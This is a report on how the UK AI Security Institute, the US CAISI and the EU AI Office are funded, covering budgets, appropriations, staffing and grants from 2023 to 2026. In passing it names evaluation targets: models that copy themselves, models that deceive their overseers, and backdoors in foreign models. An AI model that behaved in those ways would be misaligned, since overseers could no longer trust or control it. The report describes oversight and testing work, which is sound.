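# Public budgets for government AI testing: the UK AI Security Institute, the US CAISI and the EU AI Office

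## The three testing bodies and how public money reaches them

Public bodies test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to find out what they can do, how they behave and whether their safeguards hold. These structured tests are called evaluations. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run evaluations. Since 2023 several governments have paid for their own, because developers have a stake in their results and some tests draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

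The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have a body for testing AI. All three are part of much larger institutions, so their funding is hard to find in public accounts.

### The bodies and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No Act of Parliament requires developers to share their models, so the institute's staff test those that companies agree to share, along with models that anyone can download. They look for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, hacking skill, behaviour that would make a model hard to control, and ways around developers' safeguards.

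Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. This report calls it CAISI, as most of the budget documents do. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is meant to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

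Companies work with CAISI voluntarily. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards in place, a model might refuse every question about nerve agents, and evaluators would learn little about what information it could provide.

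Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a second voluntary scheme, in which developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not require licensing (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and it assigns the building of classified cyber tests to a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency. The White House finalised the framework in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). CAISI's standing has become less clear. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

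The EU AI Office is a regulator as well as a tester. The European Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, months before the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Office alone supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models across the EU. The Act uses "general-purpose" to describe models that can perform many different tasks, which includes every frontier language model.

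Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office has had powers that the other two bodies lack. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. Officials can first demand technical documents. If the documents leave questions open, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists alerts them to a serious risk, officials can evaluate the model themselves or appoint experts from the panel to do it, with access that may include source code. Officials can then require the provider to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act calls the risks in question systemic, and the code of practice that most large developers have signed lists them as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks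 and harmful manipulation.

These legal differences change what a budget has to cover. British and American evaluators depend on developers to cooperate voluntarily, but they can put most of their effort into tests. The AI Office also needs people who can read a compliance file, run a formal procedure and defend a fine in court. Even with a right of access, it needs qualified people to run the tests, and Christoph described the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as very thin.

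### What an evaluation programme pays for

Much of the work depends on technical staff, and developers also want to hire the people who can design a good test of a model's hacking skill. Legislators can limit staff numbers separately from money. A House bill on CAISI included a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap and then withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

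Testing also requires computing power. Each attempt at a test requires running the model, and a model that spends hours working through a simulated network reads and writes far more text than one that answers a single question. Evaluators who study downloadable models need chips to run them on.

Few AI specialists can judge whether a model's advice on synthesising a toxin would work, so evaluators turn to outside chemists, biologists and security researchers, or to companies that build tests. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) meant to help agencies judge the risks that models pose in chemistry. It was the first benchmark Scale published through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

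Tests that touch on weapons or state hacking may need secure rooms, isolated computers and staff with security clearances. These are expensive to set up, but a testing body that can borrow them can do more than its own budget would cover. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed that research centres already under contract to the Defense Department check the government's classified assessments, partly because they already have the facilities and technical staff.

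Research grants are the remaining large item, most visibly in Britain, where UK AISI funds outside researchers. These grants may lead to better tests in a few years, but they don't pay for current evaluations. Two bodies with equal budgets could therefore do very different amounts of testing.

### The British route

A British budget starts with a Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets each department's totals for several years. The June 2025 review set DSIT's day-to-day budget up to 2028–29 and its capital budget up to 2029–30. DSIT divides these totals among its programmes in an annual planning round, when the department and its ministers set UK AISI's allocation.

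Each year DSIT then submits a Main Estimate, a request for legal authority to spend, and Parliament votes on a few very large totals. For 2026–27 DSIT sought £15.2 billion in capital, which includes research and development. UK AISI has no separate line in the vote. In its memorandum on the Estimate, DSIT (2026) listed the institute's research budget as £60 million, about 0.4 percent of the capital total, in a table of background information requested by the Commons science committee. DSIT added that the table was not "a firm spending commitment". Members of Parliament can question such a figure but cannot raise it, because House of Commons rules allow them to reduce an Estimate but not to increase one.

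The allocation can also change after the vote, and DSIT warned that this might happen during the year as ministers redeploy underspends. The Treasury ring-fences some of DSIT's money, so the department needs express permission to spend savings from it elsewhere. DSIT did not name UK AISI among the ring-fenced items. Towards the end of the financial year, which runs from April to March, a Supplementary Estimate updates the totals. The final figure, called the outturn, follows once the department has closed its books.

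### The American route

In the United States the process starts again every year, and Congress has far more say over the details. NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House budget office, and the president then submits a budget to Congress. House and Senate committees write separate bills, the two chambers agree on one text, and the president signs it. The resulting law, called an appropriation, lets an agency spend money. The cycles overlap. In March 2026, NIST's plan for spending its 2026 money was under review, the White House was still working on the 2027 request, and planning for 2028 was about to begin (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026).

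Congress does not have to follow the president's budget request. For fiscal year 2026 the administration asked for $707.2 million for NIST's own research programme, and Congress provided $843.9 million. The money can also be approved late. The American fiscal year begins in October. The House committee reported its 2026 bill on 10 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but the president signed the final law only on 23 January 2026. When Congress runs late, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually holds agencies to last year's level and bars them from starting new activities. These limits make it harder for a young centre like CAISI to take on its growing list of tasks.

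The division of the law that funds NIST also funds the FBI, NASA and the census. The departments and agencies it covers received $82.6 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). CAISI is too small to appear in the NIST part of the division. The text that the House took up in January, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), provides a single sum of $1,249,239,000 for NIST's research account, in a paragraph that does not mention CAISI.

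The sum for CAISI is in the explanatory statement, a companion document in which the appropriations committees set out how they expect agencies to divide the money. Committees also write these statements for draft bills; one example is the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Congress gave the 2026 statement formal standing as guidance on "the allocation of funds". For local projects that members had requested, the law itself also requires NIST to provide the amounts listed in the statement. NIST's paragraph in the law has no such clause for CAISI, so CAISI's figure has only the weaker authority of the statement. Agencies usually follow the statement because the same committees will write next year's bill.

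Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, quoted the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI. The $55 million is a minimum, but the $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could spend $2 million through CAISI and still comply. Saying that Congress "gave CAISI $10 million" therefore treats the most the centre could receive under that line as the amount it did receive.

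An authorisation is a law that creates a programme or sets its duties, often with a suggested level of funding, but the money must come from a separate appropriation. For example, the bill with the staffing cap would require the Commerce Department to establish the centre within NIST (House Science Committee, 2026), and Roll Call reported that it would authorise $20 million a year. Even if it became law, CAISI could not spend any more until Congress appropriated the money. Authorisation still has some value, because an office that exists in statute is harder for a later administration to abolish, and supporters can cite the authorised figure when they ask the appropriations committees for more.

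A president can use an executive order to assign work to an agency but not to appropriate money for it. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the order's new requirements.

### The European route

The EU plans furthest ahead. About every seven years the member states, with the European Parliament's consent, adopt a multiannual financial framework that caps spending in broad categories. The current one runs from 2021 to 2027. Within those caps, the Commission proposes a budget each year. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each take a position on it, and a conciliation committee works out a joint text if they differ. If the year begins without a budget, the EU generally spends up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

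The AI Office is part of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, so it has no separate budget as an independent agency would. It needs both staff posts and money for outside work, which it gets separately. The annual EU budget includes an establishment plan, a table that limits how many permanent and temporary officials the Commission may employ, and the Commission shares those posts among its departments. The Commission can also use other funds to hire contract agents, who are employees on fixed contracts outside the permanent civil service. Money for outside work, such as a contract to build evaluations, can come from a spending programme like Digital Europe. An increase in one resource does not bring an increase in the other, so the office could have money for a large testing contract but lack the officials to supervise it.

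### Announced, allocated and spent

Ministers tend to announce the largest available number, often a total for several years. DSIT's memorandum includes an example from outside AI testing. The headline figure for UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, is £38.6 billion over four years. The allocation for 2026–27 is £9.2 billion, which DSIT noted might change as it moved programmes around. Actual spending will be a third figure, available only after the year ends.

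In the United States, years can pass between allocation and spending. Congress made NIST's research money available "until expended", so dollars appropriated for 2026 may pay for work in 2027 or later. Spending can also start late. NIST's plan for its 2026 money was still under review two months after the president signed the law. The EU builds the distinction between allocation and spending into its budget, which sets separate limits on the commitments and payments the Commission may make in a year.

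Comparing one government's announcement with another's annual allocation can therefore give a result several times too high or too low, even when both numbers are accurate. Actual spending would be the fairest basis for comparison, but it is the hardest figure to find for bodies this small. DSIT's chart of past outturns, for instance, covers the whole department.

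## The UK's £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023

UK AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced £100 million for the Taskforce on 24 April 2023. "Foundation model" was then the usual term for a general-purpose model. Within seven months, the Taskforce had changed its name twice and shifted from building up British AI to testing models made by others.

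### From national capability to safety

The original plan was mostly industrial. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would invest in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" to create opportunities for innovation in Britain. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The plan also covered safety, largely because businesses and the public would not adopt models they did not trust, but the announcement did not mention testing companies' models.

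By June the emphasis had moved towards safety. The government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick, as the Taskforce's chair. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, listed safety research as a key focus for the coming months, ahead of an international summit that Britain would host in the autumn. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. On 7 September the Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its stated mission was to build a research team inside government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

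Five days later, members of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked Hogarth whether the Taskforce had given up on AI's opportunities. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he called it "a sequencing challenge" in which national security risks came first and other work would build up in parallel. He still expected his recruits to help apply AI to public services.

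On 2 November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which took over only the safety research and evaluations. DSIT kept the rest of the original mission, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, as ordinary policy work. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) cited the £100 million as evidence that Britain was providing more money for AI safety than any other country, though in April ministers had presented the same sum as an investment in infrastructure and adoption. DSIT did not explain how it had divided the money between the institute and the work it kept, so the April announcement could have provided at most £100 million for safety work.

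### Recruits, partners and computers

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that after 11 weeks its researchers had a combined 50 years of such experience. Some came from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, others from non-profit safety groups. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, would be research director. In its second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the combined experience at 150 years and announced that Jade Leung, who had led work on AI governance at OpenAI, had joined.

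Counting total years of experience can make a new team look larger than it is, because a few senior people raise the total quickly and the measure doesn't distinguish full-time staff from people with other jobs (Gal kept his Oxford post). Hogarth told the Lords in September that the team had ten people with real expertise at the frontier. By the following May, the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). That was rapid growth for a government department, but the team was still small for the range of risks the institute meant to test for, which then included harms to society such as bias and manipulation.

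The Taskforce filled some of the gaps with outside evaluators. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on hacking risks involving AI. By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partners, including the research organisation RAND, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and Apollo Research, which studied whether models might deceive the people overseeing them.

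It is hard to tell from the list of 11 partners how much testing the Taskforce paid for, because neither progress report gives the value of any contract and "partnership" covered quite different arrangements. The co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop tests of models' effects on society. The Center for AI Safety was to help the Taskforce work with the wider scientific community before the summit.

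Most of the computing power came from other budgets. Researchers first used infrastructure arranged with the data science team at 10 Downing Street. For larger experiments, they were to have priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national network of supercomputers. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* valued the network at £300 million. The April announcement had presented the money for the network as separate from the £100 million.

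But much of that computing power did not exist yet in 2023. Donelan told MPs in December that she expected the network's machine in Bristol, Isambard-AI, to come into use the next summer, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). A smaller facility in Cambridge was a few weeks away. The delay probably affected research into how models work internally more than evaluations of companies' models, which evaluators can usually run on the developer's own computers.

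The Taskforce presented its first public results at the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. For the opening day, it planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth hoped they would make governments more aware of the risks. Donelan later told MPs that the team could give the demonstrations because it had already evaluated some existing models. It had not yet evaluated the next generation, which wasn't ready, so by the end of the year it had yet to carry out its main purpose of testing new models before release.

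### How much of the money DSIT spent

The Taskforce was formally part of DSIT. Its first progress report said the Taskforce's spending would appear in the department's annual accounts and be subject to the same Treasury controls as DSIT's other spending.

Hogarth came closest to accounting for the early spending when he told a Lords committee in September that in its first 11 weeks the Taskforce had spent money mainly on bringing researchers into government. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, replied that £100 million would buy quite a lot of researchers. Even at a generous £200,000 each, ten researchers would cost £2 million a year, so salaries alone could not have used up much of the £100 million by then.

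Harding tried again on 28 November, asking the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, how much the institute had spent of the £100 million she believed it had for that year and each year after. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records no spending figure in his answer. Camrose put the future budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total. He said it would go mainly on the institute's own staff and outside experts, and also on computing and a highly secure workplace. He offered to send a more detailed breakdown and followed up with a letter dated 8 December, which the committee published in January as *Letter to the Chair from Viscount Camrose*.

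DSIT spent £13.1 billion in the year to March 2024, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024). The financial review divides this among large bodies and broad headings, such as "Digital, Broadcasting, Media and Broadband" (£193 million), with no line for the Taskforce or the institute. The Taskforce is also not among the main underspends DSIT listed for the year, which include the Met Office's supercomputer. But DSIT measured underspends against budgets it had revised late in the year, so if it had already moved unused Taskforce money into a later year, no underspend would show.

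DSIT promised in November to continue the Taskforce's funding for 2024–25 as an annual amount, which Camrose put at about £65 million. If the original £100 million was meant to cover both 2023–24 and 2024–25, a rough guess is that DSIT planned about £35 million for the first year. DSIT did not confirm that split in its founding document, and it could have spent less than planned. The hearings and the financial review in the accounts do not show how much of the £100 million DSIT had spent by any date.

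Other departments also contributed some of the money. In its memorandum on its 2024–25 budget, DSIT (2024) listed their transfers to support the April 2023 announcement. It also recorded a £6.5 million increase in several departments' contributions to the institute, under a capital heading for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors. The government therefore moved at least part of the £100 million from other budgets rather than adding it to public spending.

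### How DSIT moved so quickly

The UK went from announcing the funding to opening a permanent institute in seven months, which is quick for a government. It helped that the Taskforce was a team inside an existing department, DSIT, so ministers could fund it from budgets they already controlled, without passing a new law or creating an agency.

Ministers had promised to copy the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and to give the new body the same "agility and delegated authority". Yet in his first progress report, Hogarth insisted that the Taskforce followed the same rules as the rest of government, and its staff went through DSIT's normal checks for conflicts of interest. Political backing probably mattered more than any exemption. Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime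 Minister's private office. The summit also gave everyone a fixed deadline.

Hogarth's background helped with recruiting, but he held shares in companies that the Taskforce might test. He took the job unpaid, on top of his existing work, and agreed to sell the holdings within its scope. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, told MPs that she had gone through his portfolio line by line, and that he would sell the shares at their value on the day of his appointment so that he could not profit from anything he learned in the role. DSIT also set up a dedicated team to clear other recruits quickly.

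Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked whether there would be documents to show that Hogarth had sold his shares. Munby replied that DSIT might give further details once the sales were complete, but that running updates on private holdings could move markets. Long Bailey concluded that MPs would have to take Munby's word for it, and Munby agreed that this was how the process usually worked in government.

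Hogarth told the Lords that the researchers he wanted for the Taskforce could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector, and he called persuading them to join the hardest part of building it. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the second progress report. The Taskforce could offer work on national security questions alongside intelligence officials, early access to companies' models and a chance to build something new. Secondments and partnerships also brought in people who might never have applied for a civil service job.

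Some supporters of the Taskforce criticised this way of working. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the same Lords hearing that a central expert group absorbs technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation. He also wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence. Ben Brooks of Stability AI welcomed the Taskforce but wanted Britain to spend on open models and smaller developers too, as France was doing. The spending he wanted was closer to the April 2023 plan than to what the Taskforce had become.

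### The promise for the rest of the decade

In the institute's founding document, DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", provided the institute could show that it still needed that level of public money. Camrose described the condition to the Lords slightly differently, as a need to demonstrate "ongoing value added". Funding beyond the start-up period matters for recruitment because researchers leaving good jobs want to know whether their new ones will exist in three years.

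The document did not state the annual amount. Camrose's £65 million a year roughly fits his total of £400 million, since the six years from 2024–25 to 2029–30 would come to £390 million. DSIT also did not offer to raise the amount with inflation. Read literally, the document promised the same cash sum each year, which would buy less as prices rose, even if the models and the tests they needed grew more expensive.

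The money was to come from the government's research and development budget, which was due to reach £20 billion a year. At about 0.3 percent of that total, £65 million was small enough for ministers to protect easily or to cut without much notice. The promise was a policy statement with no legal force, and the Treasury would still set DSIT's totals at each Spending Review. Sunak's government left office in July 2024, so the next government was responsible for setting the institute's budgets from 2025–26 onwards.

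## The UK AI Security Institute's budget, 2024 to 2030

When Labour took office in July 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and a non-binding promise of about £65 million a year until 2030. The budget stayed close to that figure at first. DSIT then cut it to £60 million for 2026–27 and planned to hold it there for four years. In October 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI models, the Treasury announced a further £120 million.

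The table shows the plans from before that announcement. The third column gives the figures for later years in 2026–27 prices, assuming inflation of 2 percent a year.

| Financial year | Allocation | In 2026–27 prices | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | About £65 million | – | A minister's statement to the Lords in 2023 |
| 2025–26 | £66 million, later £69 million | – | DSIT allocation of April 2025, revised in February 2026 |
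| 2026–27 | £60 million | £60.0 million | DSIT budget of May 2026 |
| 2027–28 | £60 million | £58.8 million | DSIT plan of October 2025 |
| 2028–29 | £60 million | £57.7 million | DSIT plan of October 2025 |
| 2029–30 | £60 million | £56.5 million | DSIT plan of October 2025 |

### The missing figure for 2024–25

DSIT's records show no spending by the institute in 2024–25, its first full financial year. In a February 2026 memorandum, DSIT (2026) compared each research body's current budget with its spending the year before. It counted the institute's entire £69 million budget as an increase, explaining that "AISI was established at the start of 2025-26".

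That can't be literally true, because the institute had opened in November 2023. In its April 2025 research allocations, DSIT (2025) described the £66 million for the coming year as "continued investment". Most likely, DSIT gave the institute its own line in the research accounts in April 2025 and had previously recorded its costs under a broader heading. The February memorandum has a catch-all line for other DSIT programmes, which spent about £624 million in 2024–25 and could easily have included the institute's costs.

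The best available figure for 2024–25 is about £65 million, which Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, gave in the House of Lords in 2023. This was planned spending, and the institute could well have spent less because it was new and still hiring. Without a record of what it spent in 2024–25, it is impossible to say whether the £66 million for 2025–26 was an increase.

The figures for 2025–26 are better. By February 2026 DSIT had raised the institute's budget from £66 million to £69 million. It gave no reason for the increase because it explained only changes of more than 10 percent. Only seven weeks of the financial year were left, so the institute probably spent close to £69 million, but that figure is still a budget rather than a record of spending. DSIT (2025) had warned that the figures in its longer-term plans were a guide and might not match final spending.

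All these sums come from research and development tables, so they would leave out anything DSIT counted as general administration, such as the institute's share of the department's human resources staff. The full cost of running the institute is probably somewhat higher.

### The new name and remit

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. These included the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

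Much of the institute's work already fitted the new description, and the change did not bring an immediate cut. Two months later DSIT allocated the £66 million. The institute had dropped one subject and added another, so it is hard to say whether its workload grew or shrank. When the budget later fell, DSIT did not cite the narrower remit as the reason.

The new name also made it easier for ministers to link the institute to economic growth. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the stated aims of the institute's fund for outside researchers included public confidence in AI and wider adoption across the economy. Ministers had made a similar argument for the original Taskforce.

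### The £240 million settlement

In the June 2025 Spending Review, Chancellor Rachel Reeves gave DSIT £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for building up British AI. The institute's share was £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The package also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies, £48 million for PhD students and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the national network of supercomputers.

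The £240 million is much more than the £100 million of 2023, but it covers four years. In October 2025 DSIT published the yearly breakdown, which was £60 million for each year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The institute would therefore start the new period with £6 million less than its original 2025–26 allocation, a cash cut of 9 percent. Against the revised allocation of £69 million, the cut was 13 percent.

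In a footnote to the institute's line, DSIT wrote that the funding "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations over the SR [Spending Review] period." The £60 million therefore covers existing work, with no stated provision for growth. The footnote does not list the current operations, so it is unclear whether they include research grants. It also does not explain how £60 million would maintain operations that cost more in 2025–26. Perhaps that year included one-off costs, or DSIT expected savings or support from other budgets.

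Inflation reduces the value of the allocation further. At 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what £56.5 million bought in 2026–27 (60 ÷ 1.02³ = 56.5). At 3 percent, it would buy what £54.9 million did. In 2025–26 prices, assuming 2 percent inflation, the 2029–30 allocation is worth about £55.4 million, 16 percent below the original allocation for 2025–26 and 20 percent below the revised one. General inflation may also be a poor guide to the institute's costs, because it competes with AI companies for staff.

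Of the nine organisations and programmes listed in DSIT's plans, only the institute and Britain's contributions to EU programmes were due to receive less cash in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. DSIT attributed the drop in EU contributions partly to the winding down of a temporary guarantee scheme. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports high-risk research, would rise from £184 million to £400 million. DSIT also said it would look for opportunities to raise ARIA's allocation further, an offer it did not make to the institute.

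The settlement for the four years from 2026–27 is about 8 percent below the promise of November 2023. At Camrose's £65 million a year, the institute would have received £260 million over those years, £20 million more than the settlement provides. If 2025–26 is included at its revised figure, the institute would receive £309 million over five years, against £325 million promised.

The shortfall is modest and arguably not a broken promise, because the 2023 promise was conditional and a different government made the 2025 decision. The settlement also gave the institute a published allocation for each year to 2030, which it had previously lacked. This helps managers who want to offer staff longer contracts.

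### Staff

The institute grew quickly before the cut took effect. By July 2026 it had over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026), roughly three times as many as in May 2024. Since opening, it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, reached access agreements with the major developers and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Evaluators in other countries were using Inspect, its free software for running tests.

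If each technical employee costs £200,000 a year, including pension contributions and other overheads, 100 of them would cost £20 million, a third of the £60 million budget. The other £40 million would have to cover policy and support staff, contractors, computing, secure facilities and grants. The £200,000 figure is an assumption, and is probably high for a public body.

On the same assumption, the £9 million drop from 2025–26 to 2026–27 equals the cost of 45 technical staff. The institute could save that much without dismissing anyone if it had large contracts or grants coming to an end. Ordinary pay rises of 3 percent a year would also be manageable, adding about £1.9 million to the £20 million wage bill by 2029–30.

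Further growth would be much harder to afford. Adding another 70 technical staff, as the institute had done in about two years, would cost £14 million a year, almost a quarter of the level budget. The gap with private-sector pay that Hogarth had described in 2023 would probably remain an obstacle to recruiting them, although DSIT had set up a team to bring leading AI specialists into government.

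### Grants

Some of the institute's money goes to outside researchers. Government Technology described the institute's Challenge Fund, which had £5 million for work on subjects such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the fund could support at least 25 projects. Paying out the whole sum in 2025–26 would have used about 8 percent of that year's original budget.

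The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which supports research on alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. In a statement carried by the technology news site DIGIT, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The project offers researchers money and computing power, and brings in governments, companies, philanthropists and venture capitalists.

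OpenAI and Microsoft later joined a coalition that already included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI Safety Institute, according to the trade publication Capacity. Such partners allow the institute to support more research than it could with its own budget alone.

One drawback of the arrangement is that OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to support a programme run by the body that tests their models. Their support goes to alignment research by outsiders, not to the institute's evaluations, so a developer would gain little direct influence over a test result. But the institute already relies on these companies for voluntary access to their models, and shared research funding gives it another reason to avoid a quarrel with them.

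DSIT's tables do not divide the £60 million between in-house testing and grants, so it is difficult to predict how a tighter budget would affect testing. Outside research would probably be cut first, because managers can postpone a round of grants more easily than they can dismiss a team of evaluators. Evaluations would then suffer later, because researchers would not have developed better tests.

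### Computing from other budgets

The institute's budget line also leaves out the cost of the AI Research Resource, a supercomputer network to which the Taskforce was to have priority access. In 2025–26 DSIT put the network's funding in UK Research and Innovation's budget, so the institute could use supercomputers paid for from another organisation's budget.

The network has grown since 2023. The government launched its Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, in July 2025. For 2026–27, DSIT raised the capital budget of its Digital Economy Unit by £150.3 million, mainly to expand the network and invest in British AI companies. The increase was two and a half times the institute's annual allocation.

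The documents do not give a monetary value for the institute's share of supercomputer time. As in 2023, that time would help more with research and tests of downloadable models than with tests of commercial ones. Even so, the institute's resources could grow while its own budget stayed level, as long as it kept its priority for supercomputer time.

### The case for level funding and the case for more

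DSIT gave little justification for the £60 million. It said the figure was enough to maintain current operations and later described the cut as "in line with the Spending Review settlement", which only restates the decision. Any further justification has to be inferred from how the government handled research spending in general.

In April 2025 DSIT described the public finances that the government had inherited as "extremely difficult", and it put economic growth at the centre of its research plans. The institute had just expanded rapidly, so a pause in growth could give it time to make good use of its new staff. DSIT's October 2025 plans also allowed it to move money between years, take funds from programmes that underspent and put more into work that was delivering results. The extra £3 million for 2025–26 shows that the institute's budget could rise during the year.

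This flexibility is less reassuring than a firm allocation. DSIT could also have moved money away from the institute, which was not on its list of ring-fenced budgets. An institute that wants to recruit permanent staff cannot rely on other programmes underspending.

The main argument for more money is that developers largely determine the institute's workload. They decide how many models to release and how capable to make them, and each new generation may need harder tests. A budget that maintains current operations will be enough only if those operations are still adequate in 2030. Irving's complaint that alignment was under-resourced was about the whole field and did not directly criticise the settlement, but it is hard to reconcile with four years of level funding for the institute, which is one of the field's public funders.

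By October 2026 ministers were asking the institute to do more. Its scientists were evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They were also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The government warned that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it was used to handling. Level funding had been a reasonable temporary decision in June 2025, but it did not suit the institute's added duties.

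### The end of DSIT

In July 2026, a week after DSIT published its annual report, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the department with the Department for Business and Trade and moved digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presented the wider reorganisation as a way to create a stronger, more strategic centre of government.

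The department that had set the institute's budget to 2030 therefore no longer existed. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that an urgent question in the Lords had put the government under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers had admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned.

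The institute seems to have moved closer to the prime minister, at least in practice. On 23 September the government announced that Jade Leung, who had joined the Taskforce from OpenAI in 2023, would become the institute's vice-chair. She would also advise the prime minister's new AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The October announcement about AI incidents came jointly from the Cabinet Office, the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the renamed Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Neither announcement makes clear which department will pay the institute's staff.

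When the government moves a team, its budget normally moves too, though sometimes months later. The cyber directorate moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, but DSIT didn't record the budget transfer until the Supplementary Estimate published in February 2026. If the Treasury follows the same timetable for the institute, the public accounts may not show its move until early 2027.

### The extra £120 million

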